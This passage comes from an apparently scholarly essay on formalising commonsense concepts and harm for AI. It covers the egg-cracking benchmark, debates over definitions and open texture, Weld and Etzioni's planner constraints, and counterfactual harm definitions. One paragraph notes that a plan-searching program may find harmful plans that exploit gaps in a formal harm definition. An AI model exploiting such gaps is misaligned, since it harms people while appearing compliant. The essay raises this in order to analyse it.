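The kind of default also matters. *Beyond Minimizing Change* compares methods by the changes they allow and concludes that almost all let you add new effects of an action and drop old preconditions. The qualification problem mostly requires adding preconditions, so the paper investigates the opposite default, that actions have as few preconditions as possible.

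### Cracking an egg

Missionaries and cannibals is a small puzzle, and success on small puzzles can mislead. Davis argued in 1998 that people best show that they understand a physical process by working out what would happen in variants of it, since a programmer can prepare answers to a few standard cases in advance. In 1997 he had contributed a problem of this kind to a public collection of challenges. In it, a cook cracks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, pulls the halves of the shell apart and lets the contents fall in. The yolk lands in the bowl unbroken, and the cook is left holding the shells.

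A theory should imply this result and also answer questions about variants. What if the bowl is upside down, or smaller than the egg, or made of paper? What if the cook brings the egg down very slowly, or uses a hard-boiled egg or a coconut? On the collection's website, *Problem Page*, Miller and Morgenstern ask for theories that handle a wide range of variants and contain parts that other problems can reuse. They add that anyone who solves a problem without difficulty should be suspicious of the solution.

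A rule with an abnormality condition shows why the variants are hard:

```
RawEgg(e) ∧ Strikes(e, rim) ∧ ¬Ab(e) → ShellCracked(e)
```

One could list a paper bowl as an exception, then a clay one, then a cushion. A better theory would relate the force of the blow to the hardness of both objects, so that one principle covers all three cases. But that principle does not explain the upside-down bowl, because the egg still cracks against it. The theory also has to represent containers and falling liquids to handle that case, and what cooking does to an egg's contents to handle the hard-boiled egg.

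Three researchers wrote axiomatizations. Lifschitz presented one at a symposium in 1998. *Mid-Sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems* (Morgenstern, 2001) took 52 journal pages, and *An attempt to formalise a non-trivial benchmark problem in common sense reasoning* (Shanahan, 2004) took 25. Shanahan used the event calculus, a logic that describes which events start and end each fluent, meaning a condition that can change over time. He complained that most logic-based AI research produced new logics and made little effort to show how to use them to formalise common sense.

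How well these theories cope with the variants is hard to say. Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, called all three brittle when the task changes. But they were promoting a rival method, and they acknowledged that elaboration tolerance had no standard measure and that they had run no formal experiment on costs. Miller and Morgenstern report that Davis himself thought very few of the problems in the collection were solvable without considerable simplification. He named two that he thought were solvable, and the egg was not one of them.

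Johnston and Williams used the rival method, simulation. They represented an eggshell as 60 balls joined by 90 breakable sticks and programmed the effects of gravity, momentum and collisions. A crack appeared wherever sticks broke, without any axiom about cracks. Changing the speed of the egg or the stiffness of the bowl meant changing a number. They also found missing rules easily. When they left out friction, for example, they saw an egg slide across the floor "forever".

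This is much more convenient than 52 pages of logic, but each run covers one egg, one bowl and one speed, while a theorem could cover all eggs, bowls and speeds. The simulation also left out many details, such as the membrane under a real eggshell, and Johnston and Williams had to adjust the shell's stiffness until it cracked as they expected. They could do this because everybody knows what a cracking egg looks like, but perhaps nobody knows what result to expect for a new kind of harm.

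One of the two problems that Davis considered solvable is about a surprise birthday present. Alice and Bob plan it in a closed room so that their sister Carol won't find out. Under the instructions, a theory has a weakness if it implies that nothing else happens in the two weeks before the birthday, or that Carol knows nothing at all. A program that circumscribed events or knowledge too broadly would draw these conclusions. So anyone writing a default theory has to choose what to minimise, and this choice itself requires some common sense.

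### McDermott's critique

In the late 1980s, researchers disagreed about whether such difficulties were temporary. McDermott (1987) attacked *logicism* in *A critique of pure reason*, which the journal *Computational Intelligence* printed with replies. In a review, Reichgelt (1987) counted Hayes and McCarthy among the logicists.

*Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (Doyle, 1987) described McDermott's targets as the views that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Hayes's plan to write down common sense as axioms looked promising partly because, if most reasoning is deduction, a program with the right axioms needs little else. But a mechanic who hears a click and no engine noise, and concludes that the battery is flat, has not deduced it, because a broken starter motor could make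 the same sound. She has picked the best explanation, and what makes it the best does not follow from the axioms about batteries. Default logics were meant to formalize such provisional conclusions, but the Yale shooting problem had just shown that they could fail badly at this.

Some replies accepted much of this. Doyle called the paper a fine critique and largely agreed with it, though he noted that McDermott regretted giving up the attractions of the logicist method. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough in describing the problems with logic. They compared him to a child who has good reasons to stop believing in Santa Claus but hopes somebody will find a flaw in them. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, a draft response, found the critique valuable but "somewhat superficial".

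Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, was more sceptical and asked what logicism was supposed to be. This was a fair question, because one can express a program's knowledge in logic without believing that people think by deduction.

McCarthy was still optimistic. In his working notes, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), he listed the qualification problem and the frame problem among the obstacles and described McDermott's difficulties as "some real and some imaginary". He thought solving them all might take a long time. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he also wrote that Hayes's manifesto was on the wrong track because it based the whole formalism on regions of space and time, which made most everyday physical reasoning needlessly cumbersome.

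McDermott's objection is stronger against a general theory of thinking than against a safety proof. Only the steps from a proof's axioms to its conclusion have to be deductive, and the axioms can be found by any method. But when a hospital decides that its list of exceptions to the rule about water is long enough, it is reasoning as the mechanic does. It concludes that there are no more exceptions because that best explains why nobody can think of another, and it could be wrong.

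## Do everyday concepts have exact definitions at all?

A hospital that keeps adding exceptions to its rule about water assumes that every action really is either harmful or harmless, and that a longer list will classify actions more accurately. Symbolic AI researchers often made similar assumptions about cups, food and vehicles. But if everyday concepts have no exact boundaries, these researchers were trying to record boundaries that didn't exist, and better tools would not have helped them.

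For a long time, many psychologists assumed that everyday concepts have exact boundaries. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments from 1956 onwards that used artificial categories such as "all red triangles" and measured how quickly people discovered the rule. These experiments could show how people learn definitions, but not whether ordinary words have them, because the experimenters had made up the definitions themselves.

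### Games and other families

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked his readers to look for something that all games have in common. Many games are competitions, but patience has only one player. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it can't win or lose. Chess and tennis take skill, but ring-a-ring-a-roses takes almost none. Wittgenstein found only overlapping similarities, like those of build, facial features and gait among relatives, and called them *family resemblances*. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) illustrates the pattern with four items whose features are AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with at least one other, but no feature belongs to all four.

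One can still define such a family by joining its members with "or", as with the list of harms. Wittgenstein dismissed this as playing with words. If somebody invents a pastime with features E and F, the definition excludes it, even though people may well call it a game.

Wittgenstein challenges readers to find a feature common to all games, but failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. The philosopher Bernard Suits took up the challenge in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game, in short, as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but agrees to use a club. The definition fits chess, patience and tennis quite well but fits ring-a-ring-a-roses badly, so anyone who accepts it has to exclude something that many people would call a game.

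### Is an olive a fruit?

Rosch and Mervis looked for family resemblances in six common categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They took 20 items from each, which other people had already rated for how well they fitted the idea of the category. Then 400 students listed the attributes of six items each, with a minute and a half per item, so 20 students described each item. In four categories a single attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. The attribute shared by all the fruits was "you eat it", which is also true of other foods, such as bread.

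The researchers scored each attribute by the number of items that had it, then added up the scores of each item's attributes. A high total means an item has a lot in common with the rest of its category. The ranking by this total closely matched the ranking by typicality, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94.

The results may also explain why people feel sure that a definition exists. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included a horse, skates and an elevator, had two. Someone defining "vehicle" probably thinks of cars and buses first, finds many common features and doesn't check whether less typical vehicles share them.

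The concept of a vehicle may still have a boundary. Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher can always invent defining attributes, and a student with ninety seconds is unlikely to list them. Some members of a category can also be more typical than others even when membership is exact. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) gives the example of a grandmother. A white-haired woman in a rocking chair is a more typical grandmother than a lawyer of 45, but either woman is a grandmother if and only if she is the mother of a parent. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman made the same point in 1983 with odd numbers, which people rate as better or worse examples even though the concept is exact.

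For *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, and asked them again some weeks later. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but disagreed about bookends. They also changed their minds about such borderline items up to 22 per cent of the time, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*.

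Hampton reanalysed 482 of the items and found 324 for which between 5 and 95 per cent of the students had said yes. That proportion exaggerates how unclear everyday language is, because the lists included many doubtful items. Typicality ratings from a separate group of students predicted most of the variation in the answers. But fewer students accepted whales as fish than the ratings predicted, and more accepted olives as fruit, so people evidently don't go by resemblance alone. They don't reliably go by biology either. In an earlier experiment, Hampton described an animal that was born to two zebras but looked and behaved like a horse because of its special diet. Only a third of the participants said it was really a zebra.

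Disagreement about membership is better evidence against an exact boundary than graded typicality is, but it isn't conclusive. Students would also disagree about whether 349,231 is prime, and some would change their minds, yet there is a right answer. Everybody knows what would settle that question, though, whereas it is hard to think of a further fact that would show whether bookends are furniture. Someone who writes an axiom about bookends is probably deciding the question rather than recording how English speakers have already decided it.

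### Killing and causing to die

In *Against definitions*, Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) reviewed the main reasons for believing that words have definitions, such as that definitions explain how people learn concepts, understand sentences and recognise valid inferences. They argued that a theory without definitions does better in each area. They also ran experiments on sentences with verbs like "kill", which linguists had analysed as "cause to die". If people understood "kill" by mentally replacing it with the longer phrase, that phrase's structure should affect how they judge the sentence, but the researchers found no sign that it did.

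Fodor argued in 1970 that "kill" and "cause to die" aren't equivalent. If Ana poisons a man on Saturday and he dies on Sunday, we can say that she caused him to die on Sunday by poisoning him on Saturday, but it sounds wrong to say that she killed him on Sunday by poisoning him on Saturday.

According to Pitt (1999), who defends definitions, cognitive scientists came to see the 1980 paper as the definitive refutation of the idea that word meanings break down into parts. The result matters less for AI. The experiments were about what goes on in people's minds when they understand a sentence, and a definition can be correct even if nobody unpacks it while reading. Nor do valid inferences require definitions, because one-way rules are often enough:

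```
Kills(x, y) → Dies(y)
```

With this rule, a program that has proved that nobody dies can conclude that nobody has been killed, even if "kill" has no definition.

### Cases that nobody has met yet

A concept can be clear in every case so far and still be unclear in a new one. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this *open texture* in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or one that people can revive from death. We could call such an animal an extraordinary cat or a new species, and nothing people have said about cats so far determines which is right.

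Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which is the problem with bookends. People can reduce vagueness by agreeing on a cutoff. Shapiro and Roberts, for example, suggest counting a man as tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. But people get a few centimetres taller in orbit, so an astronaut might meet the cutoff there and fall short on Earth, and the agreement doesn't settle whether he is tall. Adding "measured on Earth" would settle this case, but the definition would still have open texture because other unforeseen cases could arise.

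The clearest example comes from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, which Shapiro and Roberts quote. Leaving adoption aside, the woman whose egg became a child was always the woman who gave birth to it, until fertility doctors separated the two in the 1980s. Before then, both of these axioms looked safe:

```
Mother(x, y) → ProvidedEgg(x, y)
Mother(x, y) → GaveBirth(x, y)
```

Suppose Clara gives birth to a child who came from Dana's egg. The first axiom implies that Clara is not the mother, and the second implies that Dana isn't either. The theory is contradictory if it also contains the axiom that every child has a mother, even though all three axioms were true of everyone born before then.

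An explicit definition avoids the contradiction:

```
Mother(x, y) ↔ GaveBirth(x, y)
```

A program can derive from this that Clara is the mother. That may be the right answer, and English law gives the same one. But the person who wrote the axiom didn't choose that answer, because she had no alternatives to choose between at the time. People who meet such a case can decide it either way, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". The program keeps applying the old definition until someone changes it, and gives no warning that the case is new.

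Many philosophers make an exception for natural kinds such as gold. Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Scientists now define gold by its atomic number, which would presumably settle whether that substance is gold. Shapiro and Roberts answer that such definitions hold only in worlds sufficiently like ours, and that people also classify things for purposes other than science. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects instead that Waismann did not properly separate questions that have no answer from questions whose answer people can't find out. Both points have some force for gold, but neither helps much with harm, which is unlikely to be a natural kind and depends partly on what people value.

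### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found the same problem in rules. His 1958 example is a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a "penumbra" of debatable cases. The ratings that Rosch and Mervis used fit this distinction fairly well. Of their 20 vehicles, the car ranked first, the bicycle seventh and skates eighteenth.

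In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart adopted Waismann's term "open texture" and explained why studying the word "vehicle" more closely doesn't help. The people who banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet and had cars and buses in mind. They hadn't decided how much quiet to give up for children with electric toy cars, because the question hadn't come up. When it does, somebody has to weigh the quiet against the children's enjoyment and choose.

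Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, objected that a rule's purpose matters even in core cases. He asked whether the rule would forbid mounting a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. Most people would call the truck a vehicle, but the rule was probably not meant to cover it. A program with a perfect definition of "vehicle" could therefore still apply the rule wrongly.

Courts can tolerate a penumbra of doubtful cases because a judge decides each one after it has arisen. Anyone writing a safety proof would have to decide them beforehand, or have the system treat them all as forbidden.

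### Assertions without their use

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a related objection to Cyc in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a response to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He argued that a symbol's meaning depends on how and in what situation someone uses it, and that Cyc's stored assertions left this out. For example, "There is nothing to drink" may mean at a party that the wine has run out, but in a lifeboat it may mean that people are going to die. An encyclopedia can leave this context unstated because its readers supply it, whereas Cyc was supposed to work without a reader.

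Lenat and Feigenbaum defended Cyc as an experiment. They held that nobody understood intelligence well enough to settle such questions by argument, so the best way to make progress was to build programs and see what happened. Cyc's microtheories later addressed part of the objection, but somebody still had to pick the right microtheory, and Cyc could not perceive whether it was in a lifeboat.

The experiment gives only limited support to the idea that Cyc failed because there was nothing exact to encode. Its builders rarely wrote explicit definitions, so the lack of good ones can't have been their main obstacle. To get from hunger to starvation, Cyc needed an ordinary fact that nobody had entered. In the chemistry exam, SRI's engineers got Lewis acids wrong even though chemists have a usable definition. Unclear concepts do help explain why the builders needed so many default rules and contexts,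 and why careful authors could use the same symbol in different senses without noticing.

### Replacing a concept instead of analysing it

All these arguments concern definitions that try to match ordinary use. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that a useful definition need not match it. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described a method called *explication*, which aims to transform "a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Brun (2016), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, thinks "replacing" describes this better than "transforming", because the new concept has different rules of use and people still use the old one elsewhere. Wittgenstein also accepted that one can draw a boundary around "game" for a special purpose. He denied only that the word needs one to be usable.

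Explication has two steps. The first is to clarify the old concept informally, by choosing one sense of the word and listing cases to which it clearly does or doesn't apply. The second is to state rules for the new concept in the vocabulary of the theory that will use it. Several results may be acceptable, and Carnap judged them by four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most relevant cases, more exact, and fruitful, meaning that it can be used to state many general laws. It should also be simple, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity decides only between candidates that satisfy the other three criteria.

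Carnap's own example was the everyday concept of a fish, which biologists replaced with a narrower one that he called *piscis*. In Brun's simplified version:

```
Piscis(x) ↔ ColdBlooded(x) ∧ Aquatic(x) ∧ Vertebrate(x)
```

The new concept keeps cod, sharks and eels but excludes whales, which people had long counted as fish. Carnap accepted this loss of similarity because the concept was meant for biology. How closely a new concept must match the old one depends on its purpose. For example, botanists count bananas and aubergines as berries but not strawberries, a classification that works in botany but is useless for cooking.

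*Piscis* is less exact than it seems. "Aquatic" is loose too, since mudskippers spend much of their time out of the water. The three conditions also include sea snakes and exclude the opah, a warm-blooded fish. A biologist can repair the definition by mentioning gills and fins, but this makes it less simple. Brun suggests that *piscis* may be no more exact than "fish", and that its real advantage is its fruitfulness. For example, excluding whales lets one say that no fish suckles its young.

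Even this success depended on what biologists wanted at the time. Many later preferred to classify animals into groups that contain an ancestor and all its descendants. Fish do not form such a group, because a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon. *Piscis* served these biologists badly because their purpose had changed, not because of how it related to the ordinary word "fish".

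Critics object that explication changes the subject. Brun replies that the new concept only has to be similar enough to the old one for the task, and that people should specify in advance which departures they will accept. This reply is convincing for fish, but if a company proves that its system never causes harm in some technical sense, most people will take that as a promise that the system never causes harm in the ordinary sense.

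### When an explication is safe to rely on

If a biologist uses a poor concept of fish, the result is a weak paper that somebody corrects. A machine that acts on a proof needs a better concept. People who replace an everyday concept must agree on what the new one is for, or they can't say which departures from ordinary use are tolerable. Hart's rule-makers had not yet agreed on this for toy cars. The departures must also err on the safe side. A formal definition of an edible mushroom may exclude some good mushrooms but must not include any poisonous ones, and the people writing it can ensure this only if they have some way of finding out which mushrooms are poisonous.

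That knowledge has to come from outside the definition. Biologists could discover the mistake about sea snakes because they could examine the animals and find lungs but no gills. If the formal definition were the only test for harm, no observation could show that the definition was wrong.

The cases the machine meets must also resemble those on which people have tested the concept, or somebody must have time to revise the concept before the machine acts. This is hardest to ensure when the machine chooses the cases. A program that searches for the most effective plan satisfying ¬Harmful(a) may well find one that is harmful in a way the definition leaves out. Biologists did not face this problem when they defined fish, because animals do not evolve to exploit gaps in a definition.

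## How do formal definitions of harm work, and what do they leave open?

Researchers have proposed several exact concepts to stand in for harm, and an early one came from symbolic AI. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planning program could obey Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. They considered making the program prove that each action is harmless before carrying it out. They found this elegant but thought it would take far too much computation, so they tried something narrower.

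### Files that must not disappear

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint. Under dont-disturb(C), no action in the plan may make the condition C false if it was true at the start. Under restore(C), the plan may make C false for a while but should make it true again by the end. The user's orders take priority over restore constraints but not over dont-disturb constraints.

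Suppose a user orders the program to free some disk space, and has also given it this constraint (in simplified notation):

```
dont-disturb( OnTape(f) ∨ Exists(f) )
```

This means that every file must either have a copy on tape or still exist. The planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Since deletion makes Exists(paper.tex) false, the planner works out that the action breaks the constraint exactly when paper.tex has no copy on tape. It then has four possible responses:

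- If the effect was already true at the start, there is no problem. This doesn't apply, because paper.tex exists.
- If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can make sure that the condition is false. Deletion is unconditional, so this fails too.
- It can make the rest of the constraint true, in this case by copying the file to tape.
- Otherwise it must drop the action and find another way to free the space.

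The test is fast, and the constraints can never contradict each other, because the program only has to avoid new violations. If everyone can already read one of a user's private files, the program does not have to hide it.

But the user has to list everything that counts as harm. If she protects her documents and forgets her email, the program may delete her email. Whoever describes the actions must also list every effect of each one, including the indirect effects, because Weld and Etzioni banned the general axioms that would have implied the indirect effects. They did this to avoid the ramification problem. They also assumed that the planner knows the initial state completely, that every action has a predictable result, and that nobody else changes anything. They did not claim that this was the right way to formalise harm, and they listed what was missing. For example, making an omelette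 means breaking eggs, but their constraints cannot express how many broken eggs are too many.

### What would have happened otherwise

In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson avoided a list of harms by starting from the *counterfactual comparative account*, which they describe as the definition most widely accepted among philosophers. Under this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. A deleted file, a broken leg and a lost inheritance all count as harms if they leave her worse off.

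To apply this, a program must be able to calculate what would have happened under a different action. It can do so with a *structural causal model*, which has a variable for each relevant fact and an equation that determines each variable's value from its direct causes. Background factors, such as a patient's genes, account for whatever the listed variables leave unexplained. The program keeps these factors the same so that the comparison is about the same patient, then changes the action and recomputes everything that depends on it.

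Harm then has a formula:

```
h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}
```

Here somebody took action a in circumstances x, and the outcome was y. The *default action* ā is the comparison, such as giving no treatment. The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have had, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. U is the person's utility, which measures how good a result is for her. The "max" sets the difference in utility to zero when the default would have been no better. Averaging h over an action's possible outcomes gives its expected harm, which one can calculate before acting.

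Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Their model has three independent background factors. Half of the patients are robust and survive without treatment. Treatment 1 has no effect on the 40 per cent who are resistant to it and cures the rest. Treatment 2 kills the 20 per cent who are allergic to it and cures everybody else. For 100 patients, this gives:

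| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Survive only because of the treatment | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of the treatment | – | 0 | 10 |

Under treatment 1, the patients who are both resistant and not robust die, which is 40 per cent of 50, or 20. All of them would have died without treatment. Under treatment 2, the 20 allergic patients die, half of whom were robust and would have lived without treatment. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

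A program that maximises survival rates the two treatments equally, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors favour treatment 1. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility, here 30 − 0 for treatment 1 and 40 − 10 for treatment 2, so a program that maximises utility counts each extra death as offset by one extra rescue. To make the program more cautious, we can subtract the harm again, multiplied by a number λ that expresses how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one.

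No trial could reveal those ten deaths, because no patient is both treated and untreated. A trial with three groups would find survival rates of 50, 80 and 80 per cent. Given only these rates, either treatment could be killing anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in 100 who would otherwise have lived. The claim that treatment 1 kills none of them is an assumption of the model.

### A penalty that stops working

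Penalising deaths that follow treatment 2 is not a reliable substitute for the causal model. Richens and colleagues prove that the same is true of any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. If the person's utility depends to some degree on the outcome, and there are at least two alternatives to the default action, then some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make that objective favour a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another one is at least as good on average and does less harm. Retraining the program after the change does not help.

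The two treatments show why. Suppose the penalty makes a program choose treatment 1, and the treatments then swap effects, so that treatment 1 kills allergic patients and treatment 2 merely fails to work in resistant ones. Both survival rates are still 80 per cent, so a program that works from these rates will keep prescribing treatment 1, even though it now kills some patients.

This is a strong argument against relying on outcome data, but it is also a problem for the proposed remedy. The data are the same before and after the swap, so a program that uses the harm formula cannot detect the swap from them either. Richens and colleagues prove that their own objective never favours a needlessly harmful action, but the proof assumes that the program has the correct causal model after the change, which somebody has to provide. The theorem also shows only that a damaging change exists, not that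 one is likely.

They then applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a published model of how symptoms respond to the dose. The dose with the greatest average improvement over no drug was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3. Accepting 2 per cent less improvement could cut the expected harm by 90 per cent. This was a calculation, not a trial. Its utility function measured only symptom severity, so a patient whose symptoms improved would count as unharmed even if they suffered a side effect outside the symptom scale.

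### An outcome below the default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, proposed a different definition. They combine everything that matters to the person into one *outcome variable*, O, and give each of its values a utility u between 0 and 1. They also set a *default utility* d, which in their examples is usually what the person could reasonably expect. An action x with outcome o harms the person if two conditions hold:

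```
H1:  u(o) < d
H2:  for some alternative x' and outcome o',
     x rather than x' caused o rather than o', and u(o) < u(o')
```

H1 means that the person ends up worse off than the default. H2 means that the action caused this outcome rather than a better one. *Strict harm* also requires H3, which means that the alternative would not have left the person even worse off.

"Caused" has an exact meaning here, based on a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl. Usually it means that the outcome would have been o' if the action had been x'. But the action can also count as a cause if changing it to x' would have led to o' with some other variables held at their actual values.

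The definitions can disagree about the two treatments. If a patient dies after treatment 1, Richens and colleagues compare this with no treatment and find no harm. H2 allows a comparison with any available alternative, including treatment 2. Of the 20 patients who die after treatment 1, 80 per cent are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived it, so treatment 1 harmed 16 of them. Of the 20 who die after treatment 2, 80 per cent would have survived treatment 1, so treatment 2 also harmed 16, and the two treatments are equally harmful under H2.

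Richens and colleagues think this is a mistake, because people normally call a drug harmful if it does worse than no drug, and merely less effective if it does worse than another drug. But the family of a patient who died on treatment 1 might well say that the hospital harmed him by not choosing treatment 2. It is reasonable to compare a drug with no drug when licensing it, and with the other drug when judging a doctor who could have known how the patient would respond.

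Beckers and colleagues object in turn to the default *action*. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, terrible reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default action, the treatment is compared with itself, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that they never claimed default actions were harmless, and that to find out whether the drug hurt the patient, one should compare it with no drug. This answers the objection, but someone then has to know which comparison fits the question.

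### Bradley's two problems

The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in "Doing Away with Harm" (2012) that people should stop using the concept of harm. In the passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he writes that the counterfactual comparative account faces apparently fatal counterexamples and that no alternative has caught on. He concludes that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and should be replaced by better-behaved notions. He considered two problems especially serious, pre-empted causes and the difference between harming someone and failing to benefit him.

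In his example of pre-emption, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. The simple account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues solve this by using separate variables for death by heart attack and death by cannonball. The cannonball did not actually kill Batman, and if one holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and both H1 and H2 hold.

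Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. They calculate a *path-specific* harm, which leaves out some of an action's effects. If we ignore how Alice's theft affected Eve's behaviour, Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't stolen them, so Alice harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues complain that there is no rule for choosing which effects to leave out, which gives the person building the model too much freedom. Their own definition doesn't require this choice, because it always allows any set of variables to be held fixed. Richens and colleagues use another case to show a drawback of allowing this. A soldier is drowning, and his officer has a duty to rescue him. Two enemy snipers are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer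 does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier.

The officer could not have saved the soldier, so it seems wrong to say that the officer harmed him. But the first sniper did not actually shoot, and if we hold that fixed and send the officer into the water, neither sniper shoots and the soldier lives, so H2 holds. H1 also holds, because the default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead. Otherwise the sniper would not have harmed the soldier either. Under the basic definition of Richens and colleagues, the officer did no harm whichever action is the default, because the soldier dies in every case.

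So one should hold the second threat fixed for Alice and Eve but not for the officer and the snipers. Most people can see this, but neither definition provides a rule for it.

### Golf clubs and tips

In a standard example of Bradley's other problem, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the simple account implies that Batman harmed him.

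Both definitions avoid this by setting the right baseline. Richens and colleagues take not giving the clubs as the default action. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at that of having no new clubs, and Robin does not fall below it. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and received new clubs every season, one could set the default higher, and he would count as harmed. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one.

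A single default utility can be awkward when several people affect the same victim. In a case from Richens and colleagues, Alice takes money from Bob's credit card, and a colleague then gives him the same amount. If the default is the money Bob started with, he ends up at the default, so H1 fails and the theft does not count as harming him. Raising the default by the amount stolen could fix this, but it requires knowing how much Alice took before deciding what Bob was entitled to expect.

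### The same model, two verdicts

The two hardest cases that Richens and colleagues discuss involve actions that prevent something worse. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot rescue him, shoots him so that he dies quickly. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case, but some philosophers argue that she did not harm him in the second.

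Yet the two cases have the same causal model. In each, Bob's outcome is 2 if nobody acts, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if only Eve does. No formula that takes only the model and these numbers can give different answers for the two cases. Richens and colleagues get different answers by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve in the theft and including it in the shooting. They justify this by pointing out that Alice fired because of what Eve was going to do. This is a sensible reason, but it concerns Alice's motive, which does not appear in the model.

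They conclude that "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer, because the question may be about the direct harm of the act or about its total harm. This is closer to Bradley's view than it looks, since he wanted to replace one confused concept with several clear ones, and they use the same word for more than one quantity. Beckers and colleagues keep a single concept, but they also distinguish harm from strict harm and let the default vary from case to case. These are respectable results as explications, but a reader told that a machine does no harm would need to know which of these quantities is zero.

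### Consent and risk

Neither definition has a term for consent. Suppose a doctor saves a patient's life by giving her a blood transfusion that she has refused on religious grounds. If utility measures only survival, the transfusion benefits her. Richens and colleagues intend utility to represent her preferences, and they let it depend on the action as well as the outcome, so one could assign a low value to surviving through an unwanted transfusion. With the other definition, one could include the violation of her wishes in the outcome variable. Both approaches require someone to know that the refusal matters and how much.

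Beckers and colleagues discuss euthanasia for a patient in great pain and treat the disagreement about whether the doctor harms her as a disagreement about the default utility. This states part of the dispute clearly, but it leaves out the patient's request. If she had begged to live, the default would be the same unless someone changed it by hand.

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has put people at risk, but he has harmed nobody under either definition, because nobody is worse off. Someone deciding whether to let him drive needs to estimate the harm in advance, and can do so with Richens and colleagues' measure of expected harm. If the trip has one chance in a thousand of killing a pedestrian, and a death counts as a loss of 1, the expected harm is 0.001. But few real actions have an expected harm of exactly zero, so a rule against harm would need a threshold, which the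 formula doesn't provide.

It is also unclear how to add up risks to different people. A certain death for one person and a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a million people both amount to one expected death. Beckers and colleagues argue that summing the weighted harms is not always appropriate. Their follow-up paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures harm by how far the actual outcome falls below either the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. For example, if the customary tip is 20 per cent, the default utility would be 0.2.

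### Three treatments in a circle

Recent work has extended and questioned these definitions. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, generalise the definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use, so that it applies to any model in which one can state what would have happened under different conditions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts counterfactual harm to programs that make a series of decisions with more than two options at each step. Under its definition, an action that works better on average harms a person if it gives her a worse outcome than the alternative would have.

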